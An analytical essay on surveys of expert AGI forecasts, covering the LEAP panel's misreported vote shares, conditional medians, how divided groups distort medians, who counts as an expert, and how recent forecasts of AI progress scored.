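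In the first wave, in summer 2025, panelists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the "rapid" one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The "moderate" scenario is between the two.

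Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the progress made by then. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. When the institute published the results in November 2025, it described these predicted vote shares as the chances of each scenario, which panelists hadn't estimated.

A share of votes can be very different from a probability. Bouchard (2025) points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* that forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving them a 55% chance of winning; the chance may be 90%.

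To get from one number to the other, one has to know how the panelist expects colleagues to vote. Let p be the panelist's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would vote "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share that would do so if it weren't. The expected share is then

share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

An answer of 23% is consistent with very different beliefs:

| Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
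|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The published claim was right only for the first row, in which the whole panel always recognises what has happened. The formula also assumes that panelists averaged over both possibilities. Some may instead have predicted the vote in the single future they thought most likely, or misread the question and given their own probability of rapid progress, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

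The correction took about three weeks. Bouchard first complained on November 14 that the slow scenario already seemed to assume a great deal of progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no lower option, and the description might have raised everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists had thought the slow scenario was already here. The author agreed to add the words "best matching" to the report but defended the use of probabilities.

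On November 20, Bouchard added the objection about shares of votes. Another critic, who writes as titotal, raised it with the institute, which had changed the report by December 2. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

The institute asked the question in this odd way because it wants to score its panelists. People may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a panel vote gives a definite result. But a typical reader wants to know what experts think will happen, and the question measures what they think other experts will say. The institute could have asked for both by adding one line. The mistake affected only one of the report's 18 questions, but that question came closest to asking about AGI.

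### Forecasting a verdict on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI directly in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

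That is much more exact than most definitions of AGI, but a footnote to the same article gives another, which requires the system to beat "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. A system better than nine out of ten lawyers could meet the definition in the text and fail the one in the footnote.

Panelists again had to predict a vote. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year this would happen if it did.

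| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% | – |
| Median year, if they do | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The heading above these results says that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050, but it omits the condition on that forecast. The typical expert gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assuming the panel recognises AGI this century, which has a probability of 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so this happens about halfway between, in 2057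 or 2058. Omitting the condition therefore makes AGI look roughly seven years closer, although this estimate is approximate because it treats the group's medians as one person's answers.

LEAP's date for AGI, 2050, is later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2024, even though LEAP's AGI is in most ways an easier target. It excludes physical work, allows some failures and can cost five times as much as a person. The LEAP panel includes economists and policy experts, who may be more cautious than AI researchers. A commercial product that convinces half of a panel may also come some time after a machine that works in a laboratory. Putting the two dates on one chart as "expert forecasts of AGI" would be misleading.

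The wave also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, a question much closer to how AGI will come about. The institute's article about the results doesn't include the answers, but it does show that panelists distinguish AGI from the effects of AI. Experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI in 2040 will rank with agriculture or the rise of humans on statistician Nate Silver's scale of historical importance. Their forecasts imply about a 20% chance that a majority of the panel will say AGI has arrived by 2039. Some evidently expect AI to transform society before it meets the definition of AGI, or before the panel agrees that it has.

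Elon University went further in this direction in 2023, when it asked experts whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI exists. To answer, respondents had to predict both what machines will be able to do and whether scientists will agree to call it AGI. Suppose a respondent is 80% sure that by 2040 a machine will do nearly all office work better than people, but sees only a 30% chance that scientists would then agree that it is AGI. The respondent should answer 24%, which looks like doubt about the technology but mostly reflects doubt that scientists would agree. The 2026 dispute over the *Nature* essay suggests that this doubt is reasonable. LEAP's version is better, because a majority is easier to reach than a consensus and the panel has a written definition to apply.

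Wave 8 was already becoming outdated when it came out. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success, close to what experts had predicted for the end of the year. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that such underestimates have been common. Since then, some prominent forecasters have moved to much earlier dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as now expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all", but adds that such people belong to a small circle whose premises others dispute. The LEAP panel's forecasts may have moved too, but we can't tell from the May figures.

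### Ten respondents and one median

A median can also give a false picture of agreement. Imagine that ten researchers each name the year in which they expect AGI:

| Respondents | Years given | Where they expect AGI to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031, 2032 | LLMs improved by known methods |
| Five | 2068, 2075, 2080, 2090, 2100 | A different kind of system, after LLMs reach their limit |

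The median of the ten answers is 2050, halfway between the fifth (2032) and the sixth (2068). A journalist would report that experts expect AGI around the middle of the century, but no one in the group expects it then, and the nearest answers are 18 years away. The report would be the same if all ten people had answered 2050.

The median of a divided group is also unstable. If the person who said 2068 changes their answer to 2033, the median falls from 2050 to between 2032 and 2033. Journalists would then report that experts expected AGI more than 17 years sooner, although nine of the ten hadn't changed their answers.

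Averaging whole curves, as Grace and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the five early respondents are certain of AGI by 2035 and the five late ones give it no chance before 2065. The average reaches 50% in 2035 and stays there until 2065. If the early group is only 98% sure, the average stops at 49%, and the date for an even chance jumps from 2035 to some time after 2065.

The median also doesn't depend on the right-hand column of the table. Swapping its two entries, so that the early group expected a new kind of system and the late group expected slow progress with LLMs, would leave the median at 2050.

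Answers to real surveys are less neatly divided, but they can be very spread out. Alongside its questions about dates, the December 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey asked for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median was 10%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". That is too strong, but a reader who sees only the median wouldn't know how much the answers vary.

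Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of individual date forecasts behind the average curve, and these vary widely. They also warn that the band around the 2023 average is narrower because the sample was larger, not because opinions had converged. The AI Impacts reanalysis shades the area containing the middle half of individual forecasts. LEAP's range of 2039 to 2065, by contrast, describes how unsure a typical expert is rather than how much experts disagree.

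The researchers may underestimate how much they disagree. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

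## Who counts as an expert, and how good their record is

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly regarded analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. Their disagreement raised the question of what "expert" means, as Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

Tetlock now helps to run LEAP, and its panel poses the same puzzle. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and a quarter gave 30% or less. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution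 to a Millennium Prize problem.

Surveys show such disagreement partly because they combine people who know different things. Some build AI models, some study minds, and some are unusually good at forecasting.

### Builders, mind researchers and forecasters

Some people argue that LLMs can't become AGI because they lack continual learning. Psychologists and neuroscientists can best judge how much human intelligence depends on lifelong learning. Engineers who train LLMs know best what the models retain and which fixes have failed. But knowing either subject well doesn't make someone good at forecasting whether anyone will find a fix by 2035.

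Few of the people in the large surveys build frontier models. AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has published at any of six leading venues, so the answer of a specialist in medical images counts as much as that of someone who trains Gemini. Even the builders have limited authority on the question. Dario Amodei, for instance, wasn't sure that existing methods would be enough for continual learning.

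People who study minds can often spot a missing ability early, as Gary Marcus did with generalization. But knowing how people do something doesn't show whether a machine has to do it the same way, or how soon a machine will be able to do it. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict that AI would succeed in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

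Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The year 2047 is about 25 times as far away as the events those superforecasters judged. Superforecasters also learn from questions that resolve quickly, and nobody has yet had that kind of feedback on AGI.

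The builders probably have the most relevant evidence on the sufficiency claim, because it is about what known methods can do. They still need a forecaster's discipline to turn that evidence into a probability, and someone who studies minds may notice an ability they forgot to test. But choosing the right group wouldn't produce agreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

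### Money, access and rival methods

In a March 2025 essay, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. A reader commenting on a copy titled *The case for AGI by 2030* called the forecasts of AI company chiefs weak evidence because their incentives outweigh their intelligence and ability. The reader added that Amodei had predicted in 2023 that something much like AGI would arrive within two to three years. The second objection is stronger because it cites a forecast Amodei got wrong, while the first relies on motives he might have.

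Company staff have money at stake, but they also see models before anyone else. The startup that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture used an Anthropic model that isn't public, so an academic who knew only the released models had less reason to expect the proof. AAAI adds that companies can get the necessary hardware more easily than universities can. When an insider names an early date for AGI, we can't tell from the date alone whether they are exaggerating or know something outsiders don't.

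Insiders may also feel pressure to sound more cautious in public than in private. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He was writing about the danger of AI, not about whether LLMs are enough to reach AGI, and he is one witness with strong views about his former employers.

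Academics also have a stake in the methods they have worked on for years. In AAAI's chapter on reasoning, only 37.4% of respondents thought that a process needs guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning, and only 23.7% thought it needs a formal system and solver. The chairs, who include specialists in such methods, took this as a sign that the field might need to "better communicate" the importance of formal reasoning. Perhaps it does, but respondents could equally have understood formal methods and considered them less central. The chairs' interpretation reflects their preference for these methods, but it isn't evidence that the preference changed anyone's answers.

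Showing that a pressure changes answers would require comparing people who differ in that pressure and little else. Researchers could answer once in public and once anonymously. A survey could compare employees who own company shares with colleagues who don't, or show academics unreleased models and see whether their forecasts change. People who change jobs are less informative, because AI also changes in the meantime. Ege Erdil's median forecast moved from 2045 to 2040 between his time at his own startup and his time at Google DeepMind, but he had also seen a year and a half of new models.

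Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspected that people worried about human extinction were more likely to take part, which would inflate its estimates of that risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, checked this by looking only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. In the 2023 survey, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Nobody seems to have published an equally direct test of whether working for an AI company changes when a person expects AGI.

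The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one might expect from their interests. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). Although a great deal of money is at stake in whether companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work, similar shares of industry researchers (43%) and academics (47%) said they should, and the difference was not significant. "Industry" here covers every kind of firm, so these figures are weak evidence about the few laboratories with the most at stake.

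### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In October 2026, Todd reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that things the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

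| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
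| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No (most forecasters) | No |

The programming result is less exact than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a lower score of 33%, which GPT-5.2 reached on one set of problems just after a LEAP survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so solving one more would have raised its score by almost seven points. But the median expert had predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, so GPT-5.2 reached even the lower score five years early.

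The mathematics forecast was the worst miss. The 2023 AI Impacts survey put the same milestone at about 2050. By December 2024, researchers expected it four years later than that, although they now expected HLMI five years earlier. They were therefore predicting that machines would be able to do every human task 12 years before they solved a problem of this kind.

Todd did badly here too, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027. LEAP's median forecast of 60% by 2040 looks far better, but it covers 13 more years and also includes cases where AI gave substantial help. If spread evenly over the period, that 60% comes to about 10% by the end of 2027.

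He explains some of his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise from a low base, where going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The second error is a forecasting mistake rather than a mistake about AI, yet the people with the best forecasting records underestimated progress the most.

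This scoring has limits. Todd chose the items, and he had argued for early AGI himself. Superforecasters gave numbers for definite questions, while company leaders often made loose statements in interviews, which are harder to score. The items also aren't independent. One burst of progress in reasoning models could have pushed nearly all of them ahead of schedule, so the five underestimates in the table are closer to one surprise than to five.

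Older forecasting records are mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in September 2025 that subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, and *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) describes the participants in a forecasting tournament as "all wrong". But Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak evidence that people had expected faster progress than occurred. Forecasters' errors have not always run in the same direction, so we can't correct new forecasts simply by moving every date a few years earlier.

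The AI Impacts survey has a mixed record. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, credits the 352 researchers who answered in 2016 with predicting the AI revolution when nobody else did. In 2022, respondents thought AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027. In 2023, respondents said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already.

### From benchmarks to AGI

People who expected AGI by now disagree about whether it has arrived, so no forecast of it has yet been scored in a way that everyone accepts. Many other forecasts have hardly been tested. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that wouldn't count against their forecast, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance.

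Being right about benchmarks is some evidence of being right about AGI, but people can agree on every benchmark and still disagree about what models still lack. For example, two forecasters with identical records might both have predicted 94% on FrontierMath. One might expect AGI in 2028 because she thinks the same training will teach a model to do a whole job. The other might expect it in 2045 because he thinks a job requires learning that no amount of mathematics will provide.

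A forecaster's record also depends on which forecasts are scored. Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and programming were mostly right that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the economic forecasts are arguably more relevant. AI companies' revenue is a poor substitute for GDP and employment data, because a company can sell many tools that make workers faster without replacing any of them.

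The mathematics result deserves more weight than an ordinary benchmark result. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Many sceptics based their arguments on that gap, which turned out to be smaller than they thought, at least in mathematics. That is a reason to trust them less when they make a similar argument about other work, although the argument may still hold there.

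### How quickly the answers age

Survey results often come out long after people answer the questions. According to Portfolio, the data in the newest AI Impacts survey were more than 18 months old when they were published.

| Survey | When people answered | Age in December 2026 | Next landmark release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 wave | October 2023 | 38 months | o1, September 2024 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 29 months | o1, September 2024 |
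| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | 21–30 months | GPT-5, August 2025 (for early answers, o1 or R1) |
| Højer and colleagues | November 2024–January 2025 | 23–25 months | R1, January 2025 |
| AI Impacts, newest wave | December 2024 | 24 months | R1, January 2025 |
| LEAP, Wave 8 | April–May 2026 | 7 months | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Cybernews | October 1–9, 2026 | 2 months | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |

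Models have improved more than the elapsed time suggests. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 27 points in the 19 months between o3 in April 2025 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026. At the pace of models without reasoning training, that rise would have taken about four and a half years.

Some individual forecasters' claims about AI have failed within about a year. Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, wrote in 2025 that LLMs couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and suspected they might be the wrong tool. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he took this back, citing LLMs' success with open problems in mathematics. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), another forecaster checks ten predictions for the year. One, made with 80% confidence, was that AI would not play Pokémon or a similar game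 as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training. It had failed by June, less than halfway through the year, when Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. A well-calibrated forecaster should miss one in five such predictions, so this miss alone doesn't show poor calibration.

An old answer can still be right. Developers made much of the progress since 2024 with reinforcement learning, so a researcher who told AAAI that scaling alone was unlikely to produce AGI could give the same answer today. Someone who said that LLMs can't reason would have more to reconsider.

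The Cybernews survey is the only one in the table that covers current methods and was run after GPT-6 Astra came out. Besides the 52.4% who said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, Playtech reports that 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. The gap between the 52.4% and AAAI's 76% doesn't show that doubt has fallen, because AAAI asked about scaling, which is narrower than "current methods", and different people answered. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Measuring how far opinion has moved would require repeating the same question with a similar sample.

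### Should researchers be forecasting at all?

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the usual surveys, such as AI Impacts', for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They argue that asking for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty that are normal in science. They would rather ask scientists to reflect on their own field, including what worries them and who sets its priorities.

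This approach reveals concerns that a forecast misses. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3% named an existential risk. Yet in AI Impacts' newest survey wave, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 10%. These results can both be true because a person may take a remote disaster seriously and still worry more about misinformation this year.

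They consider a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) more robust than most. Bao's team contacted scientists listed as corresponding authors on published papers, and about 8% replied. The team used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, instead of averaging the answers. It also compared the scientists with the public.

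| View of AI's risks and benefits | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent: high risks and high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The grouping separates ambivalent scientists, who expect great benefits and great harm, from those who expect little of either. A single scale from bad to good could put both in the same place. A similar method could separate researchers who doubt LLMs because they want world models from those who only want better memory. But Bao's team didn't ask about AGI, so its results don't show how many researchers hold each view.

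It is hard to survey experts about AGI without asking for forecasts. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves asked whether AGI is inevitable, which is a forecast without a date, and they deliberately left AGI undefined. Of their respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. They also praise AAAI's survey for asking scientists to consider their own field, but its best-known question is about whether scaling will produce AGI, which is also a forecast. Leaving out probabilities made these forecasts vaguer but no less speculative.

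They also conclude that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it, a pattern sociologists have found with other technologies. If so, we should give less weight to a confident outsider than to a hesitant insider. But their evidence that researchers and the public have different opinions is clearer than their evidence that the two groups differ in certainty, and in Bao's survey the public had ambiguous views more often than researchers did.

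Grace defends forecasting surveys on the grounds that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that regulates AI, or decides not to, is already acting on a guess about what AI will do. She argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Surveys can also correct false beliefs about the field, such as the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried about it. In 2022, for example, NLP researchers overestimated by 30 percentage points the share of their colleagues who had faith in scaling.

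Grace also defends her methods against those of O'Donovan and colleagues. Her 2023 survey had nearly four times their response rate. AI Impacts paid respondents, kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't attract people with strong views, and compared those who replied with those who didn't. That makes the survey a more trustworthy measure of researchers' opinions, but even a perfectly representative sample of researchers can be wrong about the future. Grace herself writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and that people should treat them as rough estimates.
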